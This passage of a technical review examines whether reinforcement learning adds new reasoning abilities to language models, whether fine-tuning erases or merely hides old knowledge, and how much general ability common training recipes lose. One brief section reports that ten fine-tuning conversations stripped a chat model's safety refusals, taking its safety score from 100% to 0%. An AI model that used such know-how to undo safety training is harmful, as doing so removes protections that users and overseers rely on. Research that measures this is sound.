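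When Ward and colleagues added this direction to the reasoning model's activations, it backtracked much more, but adding it to the base model's activations caused no backtracking. So the base model had the representation but did not use it for backtracking, and distillation seems to have taught the model to do so. This would also explain why Venhoff and colleagues gained almost nothing from steering the same base model. But the direction was often active when the reasoning model didn't backtrack, so it is only part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues also studied only one pair of models.

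### Problems that the base model never solves

There is a simple reason to expect RL to stay within the base model's range. GRPO, the RL algorithm in most of these studies, compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of an answer. If every answer to a problem is wrong, all the rewards and advantages are 0, so the model learns nothing from problems it cannot yet solve.

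Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new families of puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in any model's pretraining data. In one family, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each, so its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%.

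Ordinary RL failed, as expected. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a factory handled correctly. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress stalled with the rate of complete solutions still well under 1%. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

This is hard to describe as making a familiar answer more likely, because the model had produced no complete solution before training. A supporter of the elicitation view could reply that the starting model must have written some partly correct factories, or partial credit would have had nothing to reward, and that each round of training then made slightly better attempts more common. That is probably what happened, but it means that many small changes can add up to solutions the starting model would practically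 never write. Its pass@128 score of zero did not show that training could achieve this.

On a harder family of puzzles, the method raised partial credit a little but produced no complete solutions. Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate exercises for gravity and moving boxes. The model later solved 60% to 70% of the problems in several unfamiliar combinations of these features, up from almost none. It still scored close to zero on problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as those with a ball whose path repeats perfectly.

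### Combining skills

The bouncing-ball results suggest that RL is better at combining existing skills than at creating new ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented biographies. Some questions needed a fact from the model's memory, some needed a fact from the prompt, and some needed both. In a question that needed both, the prompt might name a company's new chief editor, and the question might be what the editor's business partner does for a living. The model had to take the editor's name from the prompt and remember the rest.

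A 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned the two skills separately through SFT, then trained with RL on questions that needed both. The resulting model clearly outperformed the SFT version even at 512 tries per question, including on questions about relationships that neither stage had covered. The same RL helped much less when SFT had taught only one of the skills.

The result was different when SFT had used the combined questions from the start. After SFT, the model got 90% of familiar types of question right but only 18% of those about new relationships. RL then added little, and the SFT model matched the RL model when each had 32 tries per question. So the same RL on the same kind of data could appear to create new abilities or to bring out existing ones, depending on what the model had learned beforehand.

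Even here, RL may have worked only because the model could already combine the skills some of the time. After learning the two skills separately, it answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly before any RL. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an arithmetic experiment in which RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five steps only if SFT had included some chains of two. Without those examples, RL gave no improvement, although the model had all the separate skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which RL taught a model to combine skills it already had. The results may differ because the models in the earlier work sometimes combined skills by chance, which gave RL something to reward.

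Training a model on separate skills is often not enough to teach it to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to insert and delete items in data structures such as lists and trees in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. RL on single operations did little to improve performance on tasks that chained several, while RL on the chained tasks improved performance on both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems improved performance on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% on these chains, compared with 46.4% after RL on the original problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

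Models learn some new combinations of skills more easily than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could solve puzzles whose solutions had shapes absent from training. It learned to split a problem into two balanced halves before it learned long, lopsided calculations, and some of these remained difficult.

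The RL in these experiments used no worked solutions from outside. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a few. They gave each model 256 tries at every training problem, picked 20 problems close to the limit of what it could solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them. Then they ran ordinary RL on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

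The gain at 256 tries suggests that the models could solve problems that had been out of reach, which ordinary RL had not achieved. RL alone cannot account for the gain, because the teacher's solutions gave the models outside information. Each model received at most about 60 of these solutions, too few to cover the test problems, so the models probably learned methods from them that RL then made reliable.

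### What the two sides can agree on

Both sides can accept that RL builds new combinations out of old parts. The base model in Ward and colleagues' study had a signal that precedes backtracking but did not backtrack. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, RL could combine two skills the model had but could not make up for one it lacked. This view also fits the finding that a model pretrained only on elementary-school text improved little on harder mathematics, whatever problems its RL included.

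The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "new". Suppose RL taught the law firm's model to combine its reading of statutes with its knowledge of contracts, in a form of argument that the base model never produced in 256 tries. The elicitation side would point out that each step was already in the base model, and the creation side would reply that nobody could have got the argument out of it in a reasonable number of tries. More tries wouldn't settle the disagreement because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a finite number of tries cannot reveal everything a model is able to produce. In practice, saying that a model cannot produce something means that it does so too rarely to matter.

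In these experiments, RL took the model beyond what the base model did in a few hundred tries when the model had the component skills and some early attempts earned a reward, through either partial credit or occasional success. Ordinary RL on a broad mix of mathematics problems often provides neither kind of reward on the hardest problems, which may be why the comparisons of released models found so few new abilities.

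These studies do not establish a limit on what RL can add to the most capable systems. Their models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and many of the RL runs lasted only hundreds of steps on one type of problem. Among the models that Shan Yang compared, longer training was barely associated with more newly solvable problems, but those were also fairly small open models. The companies that build frontier systems do not publish their base models or the details of their training, so outside researchers cannot give such a base model 256 tries at a problem to see whether RL added the ability to solve it.

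## When an answer disappears, is the knowledge gone?

The views of fine-tuning differ sharply on this question. Several groups have tested it, mostly with invented facts and grammars, so that they knew exactly what each model had learned. They found evidence that models lose access to knowledge at some points in training and that the knowledge itself is erased at others.

### Restoring answers with a prompt or with other examples

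Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan made an early case that forgetting is a loss of access in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). As *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) summarises the argument, fine-tuning shifts the model's estimate of which task it faces towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The model then stops using its older abilities, but a different prompt can bring them back.

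Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the law firm's model never answers a chemistry question correctly when it treats it as a legal one. Then:

share of right answers = chance of treating the question as chemistry × accuracy when it does

Before fine-tuning, a model might treat 95% of chemistry questions as chemistry and answer 80% of those correctly, for a score of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If fine-tuning lowers the first factor to 0.1, the score falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The model seems to have lost nine tenths of its chemistry knowledge, but it still correctly answers 80% of the questions it treats as chemistry. A prompt that raises the first factor to 0.9 brings the score back to 0.72.

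Sometimes no prompt recovers the answer, and researchers have to retrain the model instead. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call forgetting "spurious" when a little retraining can undo it. In their first example, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten conversations that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. Its score on a safety test fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals of harmful requests raised the score to about 99%. This is weak evidence that the original behavior survived, because refusing is a simple habit that ten examples might have taught to a model that never had it.

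Their main experiment avoids this problem. They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To see whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The retrained model scored nearly 100% when they ran the test within the first 150 steps of training on the new people and 96% when they ran it at the end, so before retraining the model still had almost all of the facts but had lost the ability to use them.

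This is a much better test than measuring how fast an ability returns, because the retraining data doesn't contain the answers. It also needs nothing from the original model. But the facts were easy to retain in this case, because the model had learned them over 80,000 steps and the later training used a learning rate 1/200 of the initial pretraining rate.

### How old facts can vanish and come back

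The split test shows that the facts survived, but it doesn't show why the model stopped recalling them. Palit and colleagues have worked out the cause in detail for the small transformer whose recall of old biographies collapsed, partly returned and then declined for good. They pretrained it on invented biographies of 4,000 people, with six facts about each, such as birthplace and employer. For each kind of fact, they divided the possible answers into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A had answers only from the first half, and the 2,000 in set B only from the second. Once the model recalled everything, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

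Only set A's recall collapsed, falling to 12% after about 50 steps. Even then, the right answer ranked first among the first-half answers for 86% of the facts in set A. If the right answer was Boston, for example, the model still ranked Boston above every other first-half city, but now ranked some second-half city above Boston.

The reason is the part that the inputs for different facts have in common, such as the words "The hometown of". In the researchers' simplified model of factual memory, the representation of an old fact changes during early fine-tuning according to:

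rate of change of h = −α × δ

Here h is the representation of the old fact, α is the overlap between the inputs of any two facts (from 0 to 1), and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old representations move in the same direction at the same speed. The new answers all lie in the second half, so their error signals reinforce each other and move the old representations towards second-half answers.

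Suppose the model gives Boston a score of 5, the next-best first-half city 3 and the best second-half city 2. If the shift adds 4 to every second-half city, the best of them scores 6 and replaces Boston as the answer. But Boston still leads the next-best first-half city by 2, and subtracting the shift would make Boston the answer again.

The recovery comes from normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales representations to a fixed length. If the part of a representation that belongs to one fact has length 3, and the common shift, at right angles to it, has grown to length 4, the total length is 5. Rescaling the total to length 1 reduces the fact's own part to 0.6, compared with 1 if there were no shift. A growing shift therefore shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another.

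At first this squeezing helps with the new facts. The model is confidently wrong about the new people, and making their own parts smaller makes it less confident, so training enlarges the shift. Once the model has learned the new facts, their own parts point to the right answers, and squeezing them does harm. Training then shrinks the shift. In the simplified model, the shift grows when this quantity is positive and shrinks when it is negative:

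σ × γ(common) − s × γ(own)

Here, s is the size of the shift and σ is the length of the own parts. The first γ measures how strongly the common direction favours the right answers for the new facts over the model's current predictions, and the second γ measures the same for the own parts. The first γ falls to nearly zero once the model learns to answer from the second half. After that, the sign depends on the second γ, which is negative while the model is wrong about the new people and positive once it is right. The old facts reappear because their representations move along with the new ones. When the researchers removed normalisation from the simplified model, the old facts never came back.

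The timing of the lowest point in the transformer fits this explanation. Changing the learning rate or the batch size moved it from step 34 to as late as step 100, but it always came when the model recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts.

The slow permanent decline comes from small changes specific to each fact. Nothing similar in the equations reverses these changes, so they keep building up as long as the new facts produce errors.

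### Removing the shift

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by intervening on the transformer's scores. For each old fact, they took the change in the scores since fine-tuning began and subtracted the average change across all old facts of the same kind. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. An average over thousands of people can't contain one person's birthplace, so the fine-tuned model must still have held the individual facts.

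Preventing the collapse doesn't save the facts in the long run, however, so a developer who fixes the sudden loss could easily miss a gradual one. In the simplified model, blocking the shift throughout training prevented the collapse entirely, but recall of the old facts after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

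The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. They tracked 422 facts about the real world, and the model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. They taught it about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages in one run, and the manufacturers of real products that it didn't know in the other.

At several points, they computed how each of 112 weight matrices had changed from its original values and removed the strongest direction of that change. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size.

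| New facts | Step | Old facts: as trained | Old facts: strongest direction removed | Old facts: random direction removed | New facts: as trained | New facts: strongest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

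The edit restored most of the lost facts, although the direction it removed made up only about 15% of a typical change (measured by squared size). It also removed many of the new facts, so it might have merely returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, the researchers compared the edited model with the unedited model at the earlier point in training when both recalled equally many new facts. For real products, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. When both recalled 66% of the new facts, the figures were 79% and 72%. The edit therefore does more than reverse training, but its advantage was smaller once the model had learned more new facts.

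Recovery without any edit was weaker than in the small transformer. Recall of the old facts was only 38% after 400 steps with invented people, and it never recovered with real products. The researchers' explanation is that a product's name gives a clue to its maker, as a car's name suggests a carmaker, so the common direction stays useful and training never removes it. Most fine-tuning data has patterns of this kind. If the explanation is right, the law firm's model would probably not recover its chemistry knowledge just by training on more contracts.

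The edit in OLMo is also less conclusive than the recovery. Computing the change in the weights requires the original weights, so some of the restored information could in principle have come from them. So much information is unlikely to return through one direction per matrix, and the random control rules out an effect of the edit's size alone. But when recall recovers during training on only new facts, the old facts must already have been in the model.

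### Fast suppression and slow decay

Language models learn grammar as well as facts, and Luo and colleagues used their artificial language to study what happens to a grammar during fine-tuning. The language has 24 symbols at each of four levels above the visible tokens. Each symbol can expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of symbols from the level below, and four rounds of expansion produce a sequence of 16 tokens. After pretraining a 12.6-million-parameter transformer on this grammar, they removed three of each symbol's six pairs from the grammar and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the remaining three.

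At first, about half of the model's choices used deleted rules, as the full grammar requires. This share soon fell to nearly zero, first at the lowest level and last at the top. With three options left per symbol, each level took roughly √3 (1.7) times as long to reach that point as the level below it.

To test whether the model still understood the deleted rules, the researchers replaced one expansion in a sequence with a deleted alternative of the same meaning, then compared the model's representations of the two versions. The representations stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more steps before their similarity fell towards the level expected for symbols with different meanings. In a harder test, where most of a sequence used deleted rules, the model could still predict the last token about as well as possible until the representations decayed.

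The two stages depend differently on the learning rate η because, under Adam, a steady push moves the weights much faster than random updates do. The number of steps t needed to cover a distance D is roughly:

steady push: t = D / η

random drift: t = (D / η)²

The first formula applies to the suppression of the deleted rules and the second to the decay of their representations. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time it takes to suppress the rules and quadruples the time it takes for their representations to decay. This lengthens the period in which the model no longer uses the rules but still represents them.

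During that period, prompting didn't bring the deleted rules back. Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and had it generate the rest. It nearly always identified the meaning of the first half correctly, but then continued with the rules it had kept. So a tester who relies on prompts, as Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan do, might conclude that the model had lost rules it could still interpret.

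Relearning speed is also an imperfect measure, because slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The researchers retrained the model on the full grammar from different points in fine-tuning and compared it with a model that started from random weights. When retraining began between suppression and decay, the fine-tuned model relearned the rules at the three upper levels much faster than the new model learned them. At the lowest level it was always slower, even while its representations were intact. The new model learned that level in very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned model first had to undo its suppression. These timings come from a single run.

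In the bilingual experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how much French was left in their model of 34 million parameters after fine-tuning on English. They retrained it on both languages from several points in the fine-tuning. Their controls included a model that had only ever seen English, which is a better comparison than an untrained one because knowing English makes French easier to learn. The bilingual model recovered its French almost at once after 100 steps of English, but after 1,000 steps it needed nearly as much retraining as the English-only model.

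The model lost a language within a thousand steps of this training, which is about 33 million tokens, or 1% of the 3.28 billion used in pretraining. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning in general leaves old knowledge intact. The result also held for English and Turkish, which have less grammar in common. But the model was tiny, and fine-tuning used a constant learning rate equal to the final pretraining rate.

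The researchers also tested real coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these models on Python code that used only one style of indentation or of text formatting, and measured how well the models still handled the other styles. The same gap between behaviour and representations appeared, but only in some cases.

### Damage that later edits do not undo

The result hardest to reconcile with the covering view comes from *A Deafening Silence*, which traced much of the forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new text. The study trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much worse they became at predicting text such as English and code. In five models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the least active part of the output embeddings prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned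 Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the model prevented only 0.4% to 12.3%.

A third or more of the forgetting may come from the embeddings of the unused tokens, but repairing them afterwards reversed little of it. These embeddings had drifted in a common direction, much like the old facts in Palit and colleagues' model, so the researchers tried subtracting various amounts of that drift. At best, this reversed 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting in the three models. Removing the drift completely also damaged the Korean the models had just learned. Editing earlier in training worked no better.

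One reason is apparently that other changes to the same embeddings had been compensating for the common drift as it happened, so the old abilities partly depended on those changes. Removing them while leaving the drift in place made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse. In related runs that included 1% replay, fully restoring the original embeddings increased forgetting by 12% to 69%, with larger increases after longer training. By then the rest of the model no longer fitted those embeddings.

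Even so, the failed repair doesn't prove erasure. Running Zheng and colleagues' split test on such a model would say more.

Both studies used OLMo, but their results were very different. Palit and colleagues restored most of the old facts by removing one direction per matrix, while subtracting the drift after training on Korean reversed only 0.7% of the forgetting. The edits changed different weights, since Palit and colleagues left the embeddings alone and changed the layers between them. They had also fine-tuned on English statements at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, whereas the Korean training in the freezing experiments used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for OLMo, 30 times as high. The Korean text was full of tokens that the model had rarely had to produce.

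The content of the new text also affects where the damage occurs. When the model in the Korean study was trained on English instructions instead, most of the forgetting that could be located was in the body of the model. Zheng and colleagues had raised accuracy on their old questions from 11% to 44% by freezing the lower layers, but the same technique made both forgetting and learning worse when a model was trained on Korean. A method that finds surviving knowledge after one kind of fine-tuning may therefore miss it after another.

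### Repairs that need the original model

Some engineers would be content to get the lost abilities back, wherever they come from. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split each matrix of differences into separate directions. They keep the few strongest, on the theory that these carry the new task, and discard the many weak ones as noise left behind by training. Then they add what remains to the original weights:

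repaired weights = original weights + strongest parts of the change

The repair was tested on 14 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Where fine-tuning had lowered a benchmark score by at least 3 points, the repair recovered 80.9% of the loss on average. Where fine-tuning had raised a score, the repair kept 73.1% of the gain. Accuracy on the fine-tuned task stayed at 97.3% of its level before the repair.

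This is weak evidence of what the fine-tuned model had kept, because the formula starts from the original weights, which contain all the old knowledge. Discarding every change that fine-tuning made to those weights would restore 100% of what was lost, even if fine-tuning had erased everything. A plain average of the original and fine-tuned weights, which relies on no theory about noise, restored 76.3%.

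Abro and Tahir restore old abilities by removing the weakest directions of the change made by fine-tuning, while Palit and colleagues restore them by removing the strongest. These findings are compatible if fine-tuning does two kinds of harm. A common shift would appear in the strongest direction, and the random drift that Luo and colleagues describe would be spread over many weak ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by applying both edits to the same model.

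*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network that corrects the model's last internal representation before it produces an answer. A second network generates the side network by comparing the fine-tuned and original models' activations on 150 general prompts. On three kinds of fine-tuning that were not in the second network's training data, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks.

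The side network is only about 0.13% of the size of the model, too small to hold much general knowledge, so most of what it uses is probably still in the fine-tuned model. But the generator learned from labelled examples of general tasks, and may have learned what good answers to such tests look like. The fine-tuned models were also low-rank adaptations of a frozen base, so the original weights never changed, and switching the adapter off would have restored the old abilities.

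### A decisive test for large models

Several of these experiments suggest a better test for a model the size of the law firm's. Before fine-tuning, the testers would list several thousand facts that the base model reliably recalls and that nobody could work out from one another. The year each compound was first made would be a better choice than its boiling point, because related compounds have similar boiling points. After fine-tuning, they would retrain the model on half of the facts and test it on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did, using only the fine-tuned weights. Repeating this with similar facts that the base model never knew would show how many answers a retrained model gets right by guessing.

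A high score on the held-out half would show that the knowledge had survived, whatever the model had answered before. A low score would be harder to interpret. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies private information in fine-tuned models, warns that failing to recover a fact directly shows neither that the fact has been deleted nor that it is still stored intact. The testers would therefore need to try other methods, such as different prompts, probes and multiple-choice questions, before concluding that the facts were gone. *Knowing but Not Saying* uses multiple-choice questions to check whether a fine-tuned model can still recognise facts that it no longer states.

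Skills are harder to test than facts, because practice on some chemistry problems helps with others. Testers would have to measure how quickly the model relearns a skill, and the result depends on the comparison they choose. According to *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), researchers have compared relearning with the model's own earlier learning, with its learning of alternative associations, or with learning by a model that never had the knowledge. The third comparison is the most informative here, but also the most expensive, because it requires pretraining a second large model without any chemistry. Luo and colleagues could train their English-only model cheaply because it had only 34 million parameters.

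Knowing where in the model a head start comes from would also help. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language, switched them completely to another, and then retrained them on the first. It swapped groups of layers between these models and comparison models to find which layers made relearning faster. The same swap in a large language model could show whether a head start in chemistry comes from surviving knowledge of chemistry or just from the lower half of the model being useful in general.

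The testers would have to repeat all this at several points during fine-tuning and at more than one learning rate, since the small models kept their old knowledge early on and lost much of it later. They should include the rates and durations that developers use. If knowledge in large models decays as it did in Luo and colleagues' grammar, halving the learning rate should make the held-out facts last about four times as many steps. If the held-out facts disappear as soon as the model stops giving the answers, the overwriting view is right about large models even in the first stage of training.

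## How much general ability do common training recipes lose?

The experiments in small models show that old knowledge can survive fine-tuning, but the law firm can't use them to estimate how much its own model is likely to lose under an ordinary recipe. Researchers measure that loss by giving a model the same general tests before and after training. A lower score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model just fails to use it. Published losses range from about 1% to more than 30%, and much of that range comes from differences in what each group counted.

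### An early result from small models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (not the group that trained the bilingual model) ran one of the first such studies on models that generate text, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks in turn, starting with simplifying text and ending with writing headlines. After each task, they measured the drop in the model's score as a percentage of its original score, then averaged the five results. The table shows their figures for the BLOOMZ models on MMLU.

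| BLOOMZ model | MMLU before | MMLU after all five tasks | Average forgetting over the five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | 27.2 | 23.8 | 9.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 24.5 | 10.7% |
| 3 billion | 30.0 | 24.3 | 14.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 18.4% |

Larger models lost more points on MMLU, but Luo, Yang and colleagues suggested that this may have been because they started with higher scores. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and all four models ended close to that. The smallest model started only 2 points above guessing and the largest started 8 above. In reading comprehension, where the larger models stayed well above 25%, forgetting was no greater in the 7.1-billion-parameter model (26.8%) than in the 3-billion one (27.6%).

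They also found that earlier training on varied instructions might protect a model. LLaMA 7B fell from 37.3 to 24.1 on MMLU, while Alpaca, the same model after general instruction tuning, fell only from 39.3 to 29.9. Among the BLOOM models, however, the instruction-tuned version lost more, though it also started with a higher score. Mixing 10,000 general instructions into the training data helped LLaMA somewhat. Its score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7 to 30 with the mixture and to 26.8 without it.

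These models knew little by current standards, and five unrelated tasks in a row is not how developers usually train a model.

### Counting the answers that change

An average score can hide a lot of forgetting, because newly right answers cancel out newly wrong ones. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore compare models question by question. They call a change from right to wrong "forgetting" and a change from wrong to right "backward transfer".

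Suppose the law firm tests its model on 1,000 questions with four options each. The base model gets 800 right and the legal model gets 780, a drop of 2 percentage points. But the legal model gets 50 questions right that the base model missed, and misses 70 that the base model got right. Those 70 are 7% of all the questions, so raw forgetting is 7%.

Some of those 70 answers may have been lucky guesses. The correction for this assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, random picks are wrong three times for every time they are right, so 200 wrong answers imply about 67 lucky ones. The correction also assumes that these lucky answers later turn wrong at the legal model's overall error rate, which is 22%:

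forgetting by chance = (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

= 0.20 ÷ 3 × 0.22 ≈ 1.5%

Corrected forgetting is therefore about 5.5%. Subtracting the same amount from the gains lowers them from 5% to 3.5%. The base model really knew only about 733 of the answers, so it has lost roughly 7.5% of what it knew.

The second assumption is questionable. If the model didn't know an answer before and still doesn't, a fresh guess will be wrong 75% of the time, not 22%. Suppose the legal model had really forgotten only 27 answers and guessed afresh on the 267 questions that the base model never knew. It would lose about 50 of its lucky answers and gain about 50 new ones. It would also get about 20 of the 27 forgotten questions wrong, for a total of 70 lost and 50 gained, as in the example, although true forgetting is only 2.7%. Real models often repeat the same guess, which reduces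 the number of answers lost by chance. The corrected figures are therefore more useful for comparing recipes than for measuring exactly how much knowledge was lost.

### Losses by recipe

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to about 30 pairs of models, each a released model and the model it was trained from. They used 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as science, logic and common sense. The table gives the corrected figures as percentages of all questions.

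| Recipe | Models | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B and three DeepSeek R1 distilled models | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
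| Reasoning training of a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Further reasoning training, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Further reasoning training, much data | three OpenThinker models | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
| Further reasoning training, much data | two Nemotron code models | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |
| Further reasoning training, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |
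| Further reasoning training, much data | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20% and high above 20%. By this standard, most of the models forgot little, and many gained more correct answers than they lost. Most of the models that clearly lost more than they gained had been trained on a single subject, such as code or mathematics. The researchers found no single factor that explained the results of training on large amounts of reasoning data.

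INTELLECT-2 is a useful reference point because the researchers suspect that training left it largely unchanged. It gained almost nothing even on the mathematics it was trained for. The models chose their words partly at random in these tests, so even an unchanged model would answer some questions differently from one run to the next. A loss of about 1% may therefore be mostly noise.

The gains from instruction tuning should also be read with some caution, because on MMLU the base models saw worked examples and answered directly, whereas the instruction-tuned models reasoned step by step first. This difference could explain some of the improvement in mathematics, where the instruction-tuned models gained 14% to 22% of the questions.

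The largest losses from instruction tuning were often in a group of tests labelled "Culture". Llama 3.1 8B lost the ability to answer 25.3% of its questions, compared with 10.8% overall. But this group contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so it is a poor measure of cultural knowledge in general.

SFT and RL caused similar amounts of forgetting in this comparison, whereas in the controlled experiments RL usually caused much less. Released models differ in so many other ways that those differences could easily hide an effect of the training method. Phan, Yang and colleagues also report in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that open reasoning models got worse at core abilities such as perception, and warn that long RL runs risk such losses if nothing keeps the model near its starting point.

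### Right answers in the wrong form

Some of the measured forgetting is a failure to answer in the required form. Harmon and colleagues told the models to finish with the word "Answer" and a letter. They read the responses and found that models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program. Others gave the number listed as an option instead of its letter. A program that looks for a letter marks both kinds of response as wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which lost 21.4%, sometimes produced random text in several languages.

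The prompt can also change the measured forgetting for the same pair of models. Forgetting looked severe when the Qwen2.5-Coder models were tested with an ordinary chat prompt, but much less so when the prompt included worked examples to show the format. The weights were the same in both tests, so much of the apparent loss must have come from how the models answered.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) found that most of the drop after SFT came from tests in which the model has to write out a response, such as code, mathematics and following instructions. Scores on other tests fell much less. This also fits a loss of answering habits, but writing a correct program is harder than picking a multiple-choice answer, so a small loss of real ability might show up there first.

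Losing a habit can still ruin a model for its users. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general scores fell by an average of 33.2 points in the fine-tuned models it examined. One of these was Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on nutrition, which was supposed to acknowledge when a query wasn't about food. It did so 99.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 10.7% afterwards. The model presumably retained its knowledge of what food is, but it had begun to treat nearly every query as a nutrition question.

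### Abilities that exams miss

Thede and colleagues designed CapTrack to cover habits like these along with knowledge. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them on legal or medical data. The SFT set had 60,000 examples, half from the domain and half general. They also trained the models with DPO on 126,000 pairs of answers. They compared each model with its starting point on 28 benchmarks and expressed every change as a percentage of the original score.

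The average change was −12.66% after SFT and −2.43% after DPO. In a control experiment, DPO used the same amount and mixture of data as SFT, and the same learning rate. The average change was still only −2.71%, so most of the difference comes from the training method. A form of RL, tested on three of the models, averaged about −4%.

SFT brought only a small gain in legal reasoning, at least on a public test called LegalBench. Averaged over the seven models, scores rose by 2.3% after SFT and by 4.3% after DPO. The legal training data may have taught things that LegalBench doesn't cover, but these scores are no evidence that SFT caused more forgetting because the models learned more law from it.

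The three families changed in quite different ways. The table gives some of the averages after SFT on legal data.

| What the test measures | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | little change | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Share of the expected points that an answer covers | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
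| Use of bullet points, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

The figure of −12.66% therefore combines wrong answers with shorter answers and fewer emojis, so it doesn't measure the share of knowledge that the models lost. A lawyer may well prefer a shorter answer. In another test, the researchers cut off the end of a long prompt, including the question, and scored a model lower if it declined to respond. Gemma's score fell by 54.9%, but declining seems at least defensible when the prompt contains no question. Thede and colleagues accept that some of these changes could be improvements, depending on what the model is for.

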